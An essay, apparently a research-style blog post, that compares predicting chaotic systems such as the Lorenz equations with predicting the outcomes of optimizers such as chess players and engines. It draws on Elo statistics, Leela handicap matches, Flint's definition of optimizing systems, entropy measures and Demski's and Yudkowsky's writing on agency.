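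Another reader pointed out that randomness can be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only strategy no opponent can exploit is to choose each option at random a third of the time, so a perfect player's choices vary. This is a good objection to measuring coherence by a player's moves. It applies less to the programming tasks, where the measure records only which tests the finished code passes.

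Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt steady pursuit. A language model is a dynamical system that traces a trajectory through a state space, and among all dynamical systems, those that optimize one fixed quantity have measure zero. RobertM replies in a post that systems which write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training produces them. The author who had defended the paper agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every such property. The measure-zero argument shows that steady pursuit needs a cause, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce it less readily than it produces grammar.

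An observer can be wrong about the goal of even a perfectly steady system. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that when developers specify the objective badly, more capable models will make fewer errors of other kinds, until only the mismatch between the objective and the developers' intent remains. An observer who expected the intended outcome would then correctly believe that the model was pursuing a goal but misidentify that goal.

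### Whether the goal is within reach

Even a strong optimizer cannot reach an impossible goal. Chess is widely believed to be a draw with perfect play, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). When DeepMind's program AlphaZero played against itself, White, which moves first, scored 51.8 per cent with one second per move and 50.8 per cent, close to even, with one minute per move.

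A weaker player can also try to make the position impossible to win. The forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* contains a one-minute game between Pablo Restrepo, rated about 2030 on the chess site Lichess, and a version of Leela that started without a rook. Leela is a far stronger player than Restrepo, but he locked the pawns together across most of the board. From move 24 he moved only his king, apart from one rook move, and the game ended in a draw after 86 moves with no captures.

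The reply is that an observer often has good evidence that the goal can be reached. For example, many cars have reached the airport before. But in a contest, what a player can reach depends on the opponent. The chess engine Leela, starting without its queen, would lose to perfect play, but it often beats opponents who play imperfectly.

### How large an advantage is enough

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

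E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

The formula gives 0.50 for equal players, 0.76 for a gap of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. An observer who expects Kasparov to score 0.85 against Mr. G is in effect rating him about 300 points higher. The formula alone does not give the probability of a win, because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

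The difference matters most between strong players. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, beat Leela in the final of the 2025 Top Chess Engine Championship with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). That score implies a rating gap of only about 50 Elo points. In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat the engine Reckless by 59 points to 41 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). This was its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

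Predicting that Stockfish would win those finals worked well, but predicting that it would win each game of the 2025 final would have been wrong 64 times out of 100. Draws would probably have been even more common from the normal starting position. Chessdom explains that such matches need risky openings because the engines are now too strong to produce decisive games from ordinary ones.

The handicap versions of Leela show the opposite case, in which a large advantage in skill outweighs a large disadvantage in material. The results below are from Leela Chess Zero's report on Jerusalem and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and about one minute in bullet, while a classical game takes hours.

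| Leela starts without | Opponents | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | players in the world's top 50 | blitz | 96% of 80 games |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | blitz | 44.5 of 59 |
| a rook | players rated 2166 on average | classical | 22 of 31 |
| a queen, for the opponent's knight | international masters and a grandmaster | blitz | over 86% of 300 games |
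| a queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet | drawn match |

An observer who only counted pieces would have predicted a human win in every row. Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

The outcome depends heavily on how much time the humans have. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but 2321 in classical games, although it moved quickly in both. Against titled players, its classical performance was higher, at 2417. If ratings in this range held for stronger opponents, Leela would score only about 9 to 15 per cent in classical games against the top grandmasters it beat in blitz, whose average rating was 2714. The forecast would change from a win for Leela to a loss, even with the same goal, handicap and engine capability.

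The challenge at queen-for-knight odds shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. The first results were so lopsided that Kaufman gave players an extra second per move on top of their three minutes. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second was a real help.

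The humans also had little room for error. In the classical games in Jerusalem, nobody won with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. According to Kaufman, Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent overlooks something.

General strength at chess does not fully explain these results. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that Leela's ordinary networks played much worse as more of their pieces were missing, especially bishops, and that a network trained for handicap games did better. A forum user in the thread with Restrepo's game writes that even Stockfish is quite easy to beat when it starts without a queen. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one reader explains that Leela's handicap networks train against networks that imitate human players. The observer therefore has to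 know how well an optimizer handles the opponents and conditions it will face.

Results from casual games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep playing. Casual players may also copy Leela's fast pace and make more mistakes than usual. The games in Jerusalem are better evidence, because the organizers offered prize money for wins and draws and ruled out cheating.

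### Is any of this strange?

Yudkowsky called it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict its steps. One reader of his essay answered that nothing could be more ordinary, because every control system works this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead. Nobody can predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the thermostat switches the heating in response to it. In this reader's view, we know how a thermostat works and hardly know how Kasparov chooses his moves, but that difference is only a gap in our knowledge.

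Other readers thought this was Yudkowsky's own point in different words, but the thermostat example improves on it by giving a mechanism. When actions depend on how far the present state is from the goal, different disturbances lead to different actions but the same result. Similarly, the friend driving to the airport takes another route when he finds a road closed, and still arrives.

Forecasting the temperature of a room with a thermostat relies on the same premises as forecasting that Kasparov will win, and they are easier to check. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C, the heater can supply 2,000 watts, and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outdoors. The heater can then keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 5°C outside, the room stays at 20°C. When it is −5°C, the heater runs all the time and the room gets no warmer than 15°C. Anyone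 who knows these figures can tell in advance that the forecast of 20°C will fail when it is below 0°C outside.

Nobody can calculate Kasparov's limits in this way, so an observer has to estimate them from his past results. Those results are good evidence about his next game against a grandmaster but much weaker evidence about a kind of contest he has never played. Yudkowsky's account explains what it means to believe that someone is a strong player and how results can test that belief, but because it does not explain how the player wins, it cannot show how far the skill will carry over to a new task.

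## What the two cases share

In its strongest form, the analogy between optimizers and chaotic systems is that a great many starting states lead to a much smaller set of final states, and a disturbance along the way changes the path but not the destination. Trajectories of the Lorenz equations, for example, return to the attractor's two wings after a disturbance knocks them off, even though the equations, unlike a thermostat, have no setting to maintain. An observer who knows which states lead where can then forecast the destination without following the path, whether the system is a fluid or a chess game.

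In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of "optimizing system" that covers both cases. Such a system tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same targets despite perturbations. Flint notes that in dynamical systems theory these are called systems with attractors.

He applies the definition to a whole system, without separating the optimizer from the thing it acts on. For Kasparov's game, the system is the board and both players. The basin consists of the positions from which Kasparov would beat Mr. G, and Mr. G's unexpected replies are perturbations. The handicap matches with Leela suggest how wide such a basin can be. Without one of its rooks, Leela usually still started inside the basin in blitz games against top grandmasters, but it would probably have started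 outside in classical games.

### A strange attractor as a target set

With the usual constants, the Lorenz equations meet every part of Flint's definition. The basin includes almost every starting point in the state space, and the target set, the wings of the attractor, has no volume. If something pushes a state off the wings, contraction soon brings it back. But the push usually also shifts the state along the wings, and that difference grows, so the trajectory doesn't return to its former path.

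A strange attractor therefore qualifies as a target set, because Flint requires a return to the same set and not to the same member of it. One of his own examples needs this latitude. If someone cuts a branch off a growing tree, the tree still grows to full size, but with a different final shape. Unlike the tree, a trajectory on the wings never settles on one member of the set. Flint allows for this too, since he counts cycles as target sets. (His example of a cycle, a satellite in orbit, is a slip. Elsewhere in the same essay he points out that a satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge, so its old orbit is not an attractor. The pendulum of a wound clock would be a better example.)

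Flint gives a billiard table as an example of a system that does not optimize. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the balls are in motion, the balls come to rest in a very different arrangement. There is no target set of final arrangements that they still reach after the nudge, and Flint concludes that the table isn't robust in any dimension.

Flint's verdict that the table has no target set goes slightly too far. A state of the table includes the balls' velocities as well as their positions, and friction brings every velocity to zero whatever anyone does to the balls. The states with all the balls at rest have no volume in the full state space, and every trajectory ends in one of them, so strictly by the definition they are a target set. The verdict holds only if the target has to be a set of positions.

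The two systems still respond differently to a nudge. On the billiard table, the effect is permanent because the balls stay in an arrangement they would not otherwise have reached. In the Lorenz system, a nudge changes the state at any later moment, but the long-run average of z is still about 23.55.

### Objections to the definition

Under a definition this broad, optimization is very common. The definition covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and one of Flint's readers suggested that it also covers a metal bar whose temperature evens out. When another reader asked about a large black hole at the center of a galaxy, Flint agreed that it would count and conceded that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

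*Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, counts very simple systems with attractors as optimizers, under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". Most people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, which these systems are not, and the page treats agents as the more interesting class. In *About this wiki*, Altair presents such statements as the group's opinion, since researchers in this field agree on very little.

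Counting simple cases, such as a ball in a valley, as optimizing systems keeps the definition consistent but makes the analogy less informative, because we then can't infer anything about a chess player's skill from the fact that the player is an optimizing system.

The size of the target set also doesn't separate the impressive cases from the boring ones. *Optimization*, another page on the wiki, briefly describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. By that measure the Lorenz equations would be a stronger optimizer than any chess player, since they shrink a region of states about 860,000-fold in each time unit. One of Flint's readers showed that the target set of any system can easily be made as small as one likes compared with the basin, by adding dummy variables and a rule that resets them to zero at every step. Flint puts more weight on robustness,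 which comes in degrees. For example, a ball in a valley gets past more obstacles if a robot is there to lift it over them.

A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition only restates what an attractor is. The reviewer considered even the clause about perturbations redundant, because a state that is pushed but stays inside the basin will, by definition, still move to the attractor. Flint had acknowledged the overlap. The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the definition misses what distinguishes agents. An agent can steer towards its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so the reviewer described agency as optimization plus learning. A definition that leaves out learning, the reviewer argued, puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class of risk as AI, though they need very different solutions.

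The Lorenz equations support this complaint. Their attractor returns a displaced state to the wings, but only if the equations themselves stay the same. A small rise in ρ moves the wings, while lowering ρ to 20 makes almost every trajectory end in steady convection, and no process in the fluid restores the wings. A driver who moves to another city faces a comparable change, since the old routes no longer lead to the airport, but the driver can learn new ones.

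The reviewer would also replace the target set with a scale of better and worse states. Another reader gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, and so has a direction but no destination. Flint worried that a scale would be too permissive, because for any behaviour one can invent a scale on which the system is improving. A target set is enough for forecasting who wins a chess game.

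#### The puzzle of ergodic systems

*Defining optimization* also raises a puzzle about ergodic systems, in which almost every trajectory visits each region of the state space in proportion to the region's measure. Trajectories that spread out like this cannot gather in a small region, so an ergodic system seemingly cannot optimize. Yet the laws of physical systems are often ergodic, and physical systems include people playing chess. The page suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

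Ergodicity rules out a small destination only if the system also preserves phase-space volume. The motion of the Lorenz equations is ergodic too, but the measure lies entirely on the attractor, so trajectories gather on the wings and then spread out over them. The three Lorenz variables lose volume because friction passes energy to molecular motions that they leave out. A description of a real fluid that included every molecule of the fluid and its surroundings would preserve volume.

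A reader of Flint's essay made a similar point about a mushroom growing in a sealed box. There are vastly more ways to arrange the box's atoms into a grown mushroom than into the spores and soil it came from. Measured by the number of atomic arrangements, the target set is therefore larger than the basin, and it looks small only in a description that ignores most of the detail.

Flint recognizes that a sealed system eventually runs down, so he suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system approaches its targets by some fixed time. The Lorenz fluid needs an outside source, the steady heating from below. A fixed time suits chess because a game ends long before lack of food would stop the players. In both cases, whether the target set is small still depends on which variables the observer uses.

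### The information in a path and in its outcome

A fluid and a chess game have different state spaces, so their target sets have no common unit of size, but uncertainty about either can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

For a chaotic system, the standard measure of uncertainty about the path is the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Divide the state space into cells and record which cell the state is in at regular intervals of length τ. If p is the probability of a particular record of n readings, then the entropy of such records, Hₙ, is −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible records. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the entropy per unit of time for very long records:

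h = sup lim (n → ∞) Hₙ/(nτ)

Here "sup" means the highest value obtainable from any division into cells. *About the role of chaos and coarse graining in Statistical Mechanics* (2014) explains that, physically, the number of reasonably likely paths from one very small cell grows in proportion to e^(ht). Natural logarithms give h in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The map that multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole part is a simple case. Each step reveals one new digit, so the entropy rate h is ln 10 nats, or 3.32 bits, per step. Recording the first digit at each of 100 steps takes 332 bits. Recording the first digit of the final state takes 3.32 bits, however many steps came before.

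Few systems are so easy to analyse from the definition, but Pesin's identity provides a short cut by equating h with the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. According to *Pesin entropy formula* (Hasselblatt and Pesin, 2008), this sum is an upper limit on h for any invariant measure, and h reaches it only for SRB measures. An unstable cycle on the Lorenz attractor illustrates the difference. Nearby trajectories separate from the cycle, so it has a positive exponent, but a trajectory exactly on it repeats the same record for ever and generates no new information.

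Tucker proved that the Lorenz attractor has an SRB measure. Its only positive Lyapunov exponent is 0.906, so a typical path generates 0.906 nats, or about 1.31 bits, of information per time unit. This agrees with the horizon formula, because one more decimal digit in the initial measurement adds 3.32 bits, which extends the forecast by about 2.5 time units. Over 100 time units a path generates about 131 bits, so there are about 10³⁹ likely paths from practically the same start.

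Uncertainty about the final state, by contrast, has a limit in a bounded region. *Quantum Lyapunov Spectrum* (2018) describes a small patch of possible states on a grid. As the patch stretches, it covers more cells, but in a bounded region it eventually runs out of new ones. About 1.2 million cubes with sides of one unit cover the whole trapping region of the Lorenz equations, so at that resolution the uncertainty about the final state can never exceed about 20 bits, however long the path.

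Latora and Baranger (1998), in *Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy-Rate vs. Physical Entropy*, simulated this levelling-off in several frictionless chaotic maps. One map shears a square and folds the parts that stick out back inside. They divided the square into 160,000 cells, placed a million points in a single cell and followed them. After a short initial stage, the uncertainty about a point's cell grew at the rate h, about 1.39 bits per step for this map. It then levelled off towards 17.3 bits, the value for points spread evenly over the square. At 1.39 bits per step, reaching that value takes about a dozen steps, whereas a path of 100 steps generates about 139 bits.

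The growth before the plateau is not always so regular. *The production rate of the coarse grained Gibbs entropy* calls the link between this growth and h "rather loose" except in special systems, where errors grow at nearly the same rate everywhere and on a single timescale. Latora and Baranger had to average 1,000 runs to recover the expected rate in a map that was only partly chaotic. Errors grow unevenly in the Lorenz system, so we shouldn't expect the uncertainty to rise by exactly 1.31 bits per time unit before it levels off. The number of cells determines the ceiling, whatever the growth rate.

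A system can have a ceiling on uncertainty without having a predictable destination. Latora and Baranger's maps have no attractor, and the long-range forecast for them is that the state could be anywhere in the square. The Lorenz forecast is more informative because its ceiling is lower than the size of the region alone would imply. Each extra decimal digit of resolution multiplies the number of cells in the trapping region by 1,000, but the attractor has dimension 2.06, so the number needed to cover it grows only by a factor of about 115. Knowing the attractor therefore reduces the forecaster's uncertainty by about 3.1 bits for each extra digit.

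### Bits in a chess game

For chess, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* measures path entropy, which is how widely AlphaZero's neural network spreads its probability over the first ten moves by each side. The entropy was 28.58 nats, or about 41 bits, the same as for a choice among 2.58 trillion equally likely openings. Choosing evenly among all legal moves would give about 94 bits. The result of the game has at most 1.58 bits of entropy, the amount for three equally likely outcomes.

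The 41 bits come from the probabilities the network assigns to moves before the program searches ahead. AlphaZero's actual play is nearly deterministic, so the researchers had to choose the opening moves partly at random to get varied games. The figure covers only the opening and excludes any entropy the rest of the game would add.

The researchers also trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess. In one, pawns can advance only one square at a time, which raised the entropy of the opening to about 56 bits, yet this variant was among those with the most draws. In "Torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, the entropy was only about 40 bits, and decisive games were more common than in ordinary chess. Results can therefore vary less even when there is a wider choice of paths. This is not a general rule, since the variant in which pawns can advance two squares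 from their second or third rank had higher entropy and more decisive games than ordinary chess.

Draws became more common in every version when AlphaZero had longer to think. Better play made the result easier to forecast, even though neither side was trying to draw. The two sides were equally strong optimizers with opposite goals, so they largely cancelled each other out. In Flint's terms, the board and both players can form a system that tends towards a draw even though each player's own target set is a win.

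The forecast about Kasparov involves a mismatch in strength instead. The example odds of 75, 20 and 5 per cent for a win, a draw and a loss leave 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the result, 0.59 bits less than if all three results seemed equally likely. The reduction is small because uncertainty about three possible results can be at most 1.58 bits, even if both players move at random. Low uncertainty about the result is therefore evidence of Kasparov's skill only if the result would have been harder to forecast with a weaker player in his place.

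## Replacing each step with a random draw

In 2008, Yudkowsky published *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay about Kasparov and the drive to the airport. One reader asked in the discussion on GreaterWrong, "Is gravity really such a genius?", arguing that a ball's path through a pinball machine is also very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole.

Another reader answered by simplifying the machine to a board on which the ball falls left or right at each of several points. Someone who knows the probability of each fall can work out from those probabilities alone that the ball will reach the bottom. But to work out that Kasparov will win, one has to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his moves.

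Suppose the board has ten rows of pegs. The ball has 1,024 possible paths, but it drops one row at each peg whichever way it bounces, so it always reaches the bottom. Of those paths, 252 end in the middle slot, so if left and right are equally likely, the ball lands there about 24.6 per cent of the time. Tossing a fair coin ten times and counting the heads gives the same distribution over the slots.

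This suggests testing any process with an unpredictable path by replacing each step with a random draw from the observer's probabilities for that step and checking whether the destination changes.

### Coin tosses in place of a chaotic map

Chaotic systems can pass this test exactly. The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part:

x → 2x mod 1

The doubling map is the binary counterpart of the multiply-by-ten map, so each step deletes the first binary digit after the point. That digit is 0 when x is in the left half of the interval and 1 when it is in the right half. Recording this digit at each step therefore gives the binary digits of the starting number, in order.

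If the starting number is chosen uniformly at random, its binary digits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So for all starting numbers except a set of zero length, any pattern of n halves appears with a long-run frequency of 1/2ⁿ, as it would in tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose a coin flip decides at each step whether the next half is left or right. Ten flips have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the true record, so the coin is useless for forecasting the path. But the long-run share of time spent in each region stays the same. A typical trajectory of the map spends a quarter of its time between 1/4 and 1/2, where the first two binary digits are 0 and 1, and the coin also produces a left followed by a right a quarter of the time. On a computer, the coin reproduces these shares better than the map does, because a stored number soon runs out of digits, as in the multiply-by-ten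 map.

Few chaotic systems correspond so neatly to a fair coin, but in 1960 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a method that works approximately for many others. It divides the state space into small cells and calculates, for each pair of cells, what fraction of the first cell the system's rule carries into the second in one step. These fractions are the probabilities of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next cell depends only on the present one. The fraction of time the chain spends in each cell over the long run is easy to compute and gives an estimate of the system's invariant measure. *Extracting dynamical behaviour via Markov models* notes that such a chain contains much less information than the original system. It can still be used to estimate how fast the system mixes.

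The estimate can be poor when the cells are large. A typical trajectory of the logistic map with r = 4 spends half its time in the left half of the interval. With two cells, the left half and the right half, Ulam's method gives an estimate of 29 per cent, which rises to 34 per cent with four equal cells and 41 per cent with eight. The method treats the points in a cell as evenly spread, but real trajectories of this map cluster near 0 and 1.

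The randomness itself does no harm here. If the forecaster instead counts how often a very long trajectory moves from each cell to each other cell, and uses those frequencies as the probabilities, the chain's long-run shares are exactly right, even with two cells. (The drawback is that anyone with such a trajectory could have read the shares off it directly.)

Tien-Yien Li proved in 1976 that Ulam's estimates approach the true shares as the cells shrink, for maps made of smooth pieces that are everywhere steeper than 2. Convergence is harder to prove when the slope at a fixed point is exactly 1, because trajectories near that point take a very long time to leave. *Ulam's Method with Indifferent Repellers* covers a family of such maps in which a constant α sets how slowly they leave, and proves convergence for α between 0 and 1. For larger α, a typical trajectory spends nearly all its time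 close to the fixed point, and there is no spread-out distribution for the method to estimate.

The method can also lose information that the real system keeps. In Werndl's example of the rotating disc, each trajectory stays at a fixed distance from the centre. If the cells are squares, each covers a range of distances, so the random draws let the state drift from one circle to another. After enough steps, the chain's forecast no longer depends on the starting distance. Smaller cells slow the drift without stopping it. Similarly, if a cell straddles the boundary between two basins, the random draws will send some trajectories to the wrong attractor.

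### RandomBlue

Arbital applies the test to Deep Blue with a hypothetical opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves in the same position. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in any position. But if you are an ordinary player, you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

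You also react differently to a surprise. Suppose Deep Blue has an ordinary move that you think would give it a 60 per cent chance of winning, and an absurd-looking queen sacrifice that you think has a 5 per cent chance of working. If the sacrifice works, Deep Blue would win 95 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, Deep Blue would win only 5 per cent of the time. Deep Blue can calculate whether the sacrifice works and will play it only if it does, so you think there is a 5 per cent chance that Deep Blue will play it.

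If Deep Blue then gives up its queen, you should raise its chance of winning to 95 per cent. It chose the sacrifice after comparing it with the ordinary move, so the sacrifice must be better than it looked to you. RandomBlue plays the sacrifice 5 per cent of the time whether it works or not, so you learn nothing about its merit from seeing it, and the chance of a win is only 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent. (To isolate the effect of one move, this assumes that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases.) Before the move, you would have put the chances at about 62 per cent for Deep Blue and 57 per cent for RandomBlue. That difference is small, but it can add up over the dozens of moves in a game.

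RandomBlue should be even weaker than you, because you would always play the best move you could find, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expect Deep Blue to.

Researchers have built players much like RandomBlue from forecasts of human moves. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called Allie on 91 million online blitz games. Allie takes the two players' ratings and the moves so far, and gives a probability for every possible next move. They let it play people online, drawing each move at random according to the probabilities Allie gave for a player with the opponent's rating. It was a fairly even match for players below 2100, but scored 11.1 per cent against players above 2400. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136.

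When Allie also looked ahead, examining about 50 continuations per move on average, its performance against the 2500-rated players rose by almost 400 rating points, to 2528. Its average accuracy in predicting human moves across the whole range of players rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

Part of the weakness came from the probabilities, because looking ahead improved Allie's predictions for players rated above 2300. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found a larger effect among players rated above 3000. Adding an engine's search results to a network that imitates human play raised the share of blitz moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The probabilities for strong players' moves can therefore be improved, but these improvements came from calculating how good the moves were.

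Other networks that imitate people have the same problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a version of the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. Its successor, Maia-3 (*Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts human moves more accurately, but still gets only 57.1 per cent of them right.

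A network that imitates people can be stronger than they are if it always plays the most likely move instead of drawing one at random. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on games by players rated no higher than 1000. It played at about 1500 when it almost always chose the most likely move. Weak players make different mistakes, so choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote and filters out many of them. The paper also proves, in an idealised setting, that a network that simply draws its moves at random cannot do better than the best player it imitates.

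This helps less against strong opponents. Allie played the most likely move for someone rated 2500 and still lost three-quarters of its games against players rated above 2400. If you always played the move you thought Deep Blue was most likely to make, you would mostly be playing the move you thought was best, as you would have done anyway.

### Ten junctions

The airport example shows the same difference with simpler numbers. Suppose the route has ten junctions, each with one right turning and one wrong one, and a single wrong turn means missing the flight. The passenger doesn't know the city, so they give each turning a probability of one half.

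A local driver takes the right turning at all ten junctions and arrives, while a driver who tosses a coin at each junction arrives with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The passenger's forecast for each turn is the same with both drivers, and equally well calibrated. The forecast for the whole journey is also the same, because the passenger gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of turns a probability of 1 in 1,024 with either driver.

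The local's turns depend on the layout of the city, so when the local turns left, the passenger learns that left was the way to the airport. The passenger learns nothing about the city from the other driver's left turn. Ten steps of the doubling map also have 1,024 equally likely records, but the long-run shares depend only on the record. There is no additional fact, like the layout of the streets, that the map's steps fit and the coin's do not.

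Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimizer's power by how unlikely a result that good would be under some baseline. Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, suggests that the baseline in the airport example could be a friend who turns at random. If there are ten junctions and this friend has a one in 1,024 chance of arriving, then arriving counts as log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of optimization. The pinball scores 0 bits because random falls take it to the hole every time. In the discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader argued similarly about the growth of entropy that someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure the outcome will be in a class containing 99.9999 per cent of all states knows nothing.

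Demski, an AI alignment researcher, finds this baseline artificial. If the passenger sampled whole journeys from everything they believed, the friend would make unpredictable turns in each one and still reach the airport. To get the random driver, the passenger must drop only the belief that the friend is capable. A reader of the essay replied that people do this easily, for instance when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation. Demski agreed that this often works, but doubted that anyone could define the operation mathematically without first having a way to detect agents.

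### Whether the probabilities already contain the result

Demski's complete scenarios suggest the objection that the random draws may fail only because they use a small part of what the observer believes. An observer with a probability for every combination of moves and their unknown merits could add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the optimizer succeeds.

This is correct for the ten junctions. There are 1,024 possible layouts of correct turns and 1,024 possible sequences of turns, which makes 1,048,576 combinations. With the local driving, the passenger gives equal probability to the 1,024 combinations in which the turns fit the layout and none to the rest, so the probability of arriving is 1. With the random driver, every combination is equally likely, so the probability of arriving is 1,024 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 1,024. The passenger's confidence in the local therefore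 follows by ordinary probability theory from their joint probabilities for the turns and the layout, though not from their probabilities for the turns alone.

The objection goes further in chess, where there is no hidden layout and the moves alone determine the result. The probability of a whole game is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If your beliefs were fully consistent, drawing each move from them, given the moves so far, would produce wins exactly as often as you expected Deep Blue to win. Anyone who expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose must therefore have inconsistent beliefs.

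Arbital accepts this and says that the difference is possible only because people lack logical omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of what they already know. That explanation is right for chess, but the airport example doesn't depend on it. A logically omniscient passenger without a map would still give even odds at every junction and still be sure that the local driver would arrive.

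An ordinary player can discover the inconsistency by playing a few games against RandomBlue, but removing it is much harder. If moves drawn at random from the player's probabilities got results as good as Deep Blue's, the player could play as well as Deep Blue by making the draws. The argument that nobody weaker than Deep Blue can predict all its moves therefore applies to probabilities too. A weaker player's probabilities can be well calibrated, but they can't be good enough to win with. The player could remove the inconsistency by no longer expecting Deep Blue to win, but that would be a mistake, because Deep Blue's past results are better evidence about who will win than the player's guesses about its moves.

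For an observer with enough knowledge and computing power, the difference disappears. In *Vingean Agency*, Demski imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can best predict Alice by asking what would serve her goals. If Bob comes to understand the world better than Alice does, he can predict her actions directly, and this kind of agency vanishes.

A reader of that essay asked why this was a problem. You can predict that a helium balloon will rise if you know about the density of gases. Someone who could follow every molecule would make the same prediction without using density, but that doesn't make density a bad concept. Demski replied that the problem is with the standard theory of rational choice, which leaves out this side of agency because it describes agents as if the observer could predict all their decisions. Another reader connected the idea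 to computing power, since the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little of it and not to an observer with plenty.

The doubling map's long-run shares don't depend on what the observer knows. Drawing each step with even odds reproduces them, and an observer who knew every digit of the starting number would find the same shares.

In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski proposes another way to recognise an optimizer, without imagining a random one. An observer sees something as an agent with a certain goal if the observer, after learning its choice, would make the same choice to pursue that goal. A passenger who learned that the local had turned left would turn left too, but would have no reason to copy the random driver. A reader pointed out that, by this definition, a strong chess player would not see a weaker one as an agent, because the strong player would often choose a different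 move. Demski's answer is to judge the weaker player from the perspective of an observer with less knowledge or computing power, who could still learn something from the moves.

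## Differences in ignorance, arrival and response to obstacles

A weather forecaster needs better measurements to see further ahead, whereas a spectator trying to predict Deep Blue's moves needs to be better at chess or have a computer that is. The two cases also differ in whether the unpredictable part of the path comes before or after arrival, and in what happens when something blocks the way.

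### Precision and ability

If a forecaster measures the state of the Lorenz system to within 10⁻⁶, the forecast fails after about 17.8 time units, and a computer a million times faster would not postpone the failure. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who writes that for forecasts in general, more computing power doesn't help beyond a certain time because uncertainty dominates. He infers that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

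Computing power does help if someone specifies the starting state exactly, for example as x = y = z = 1. Errors in the Lorenz system grow tenfold about every 2.5 time units, so a program that carries some 400 extra digits can compute the state at time 1,000. This wouldn't work for a real fluid, because no instrument could measure its starting state to 400 digits.

Forecasters of real systems can only assume that their rule is right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the faithful model assumption. More thought can improve a weather model and its forecasts, but measurement error still limits the forecasts.

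Vinge's law, which began as a rule about fiction, is the usual explanation for the observer's ignorance about optimizers. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives Yudkowsky's version, in which a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Authors can cheat a little by choosing only puzzles the character can solve, or by going back and planting a useful object in an earlier chapter. The science fiction writer Larry Niven noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Authors therefore find it easier to portray a fast thinker than a deep one.

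Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the law to real agents. Where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. As with Deep Blue, the reason is that anyone who could predict every move could play equally well. However, an equally good player may still be unable to predict the moves.
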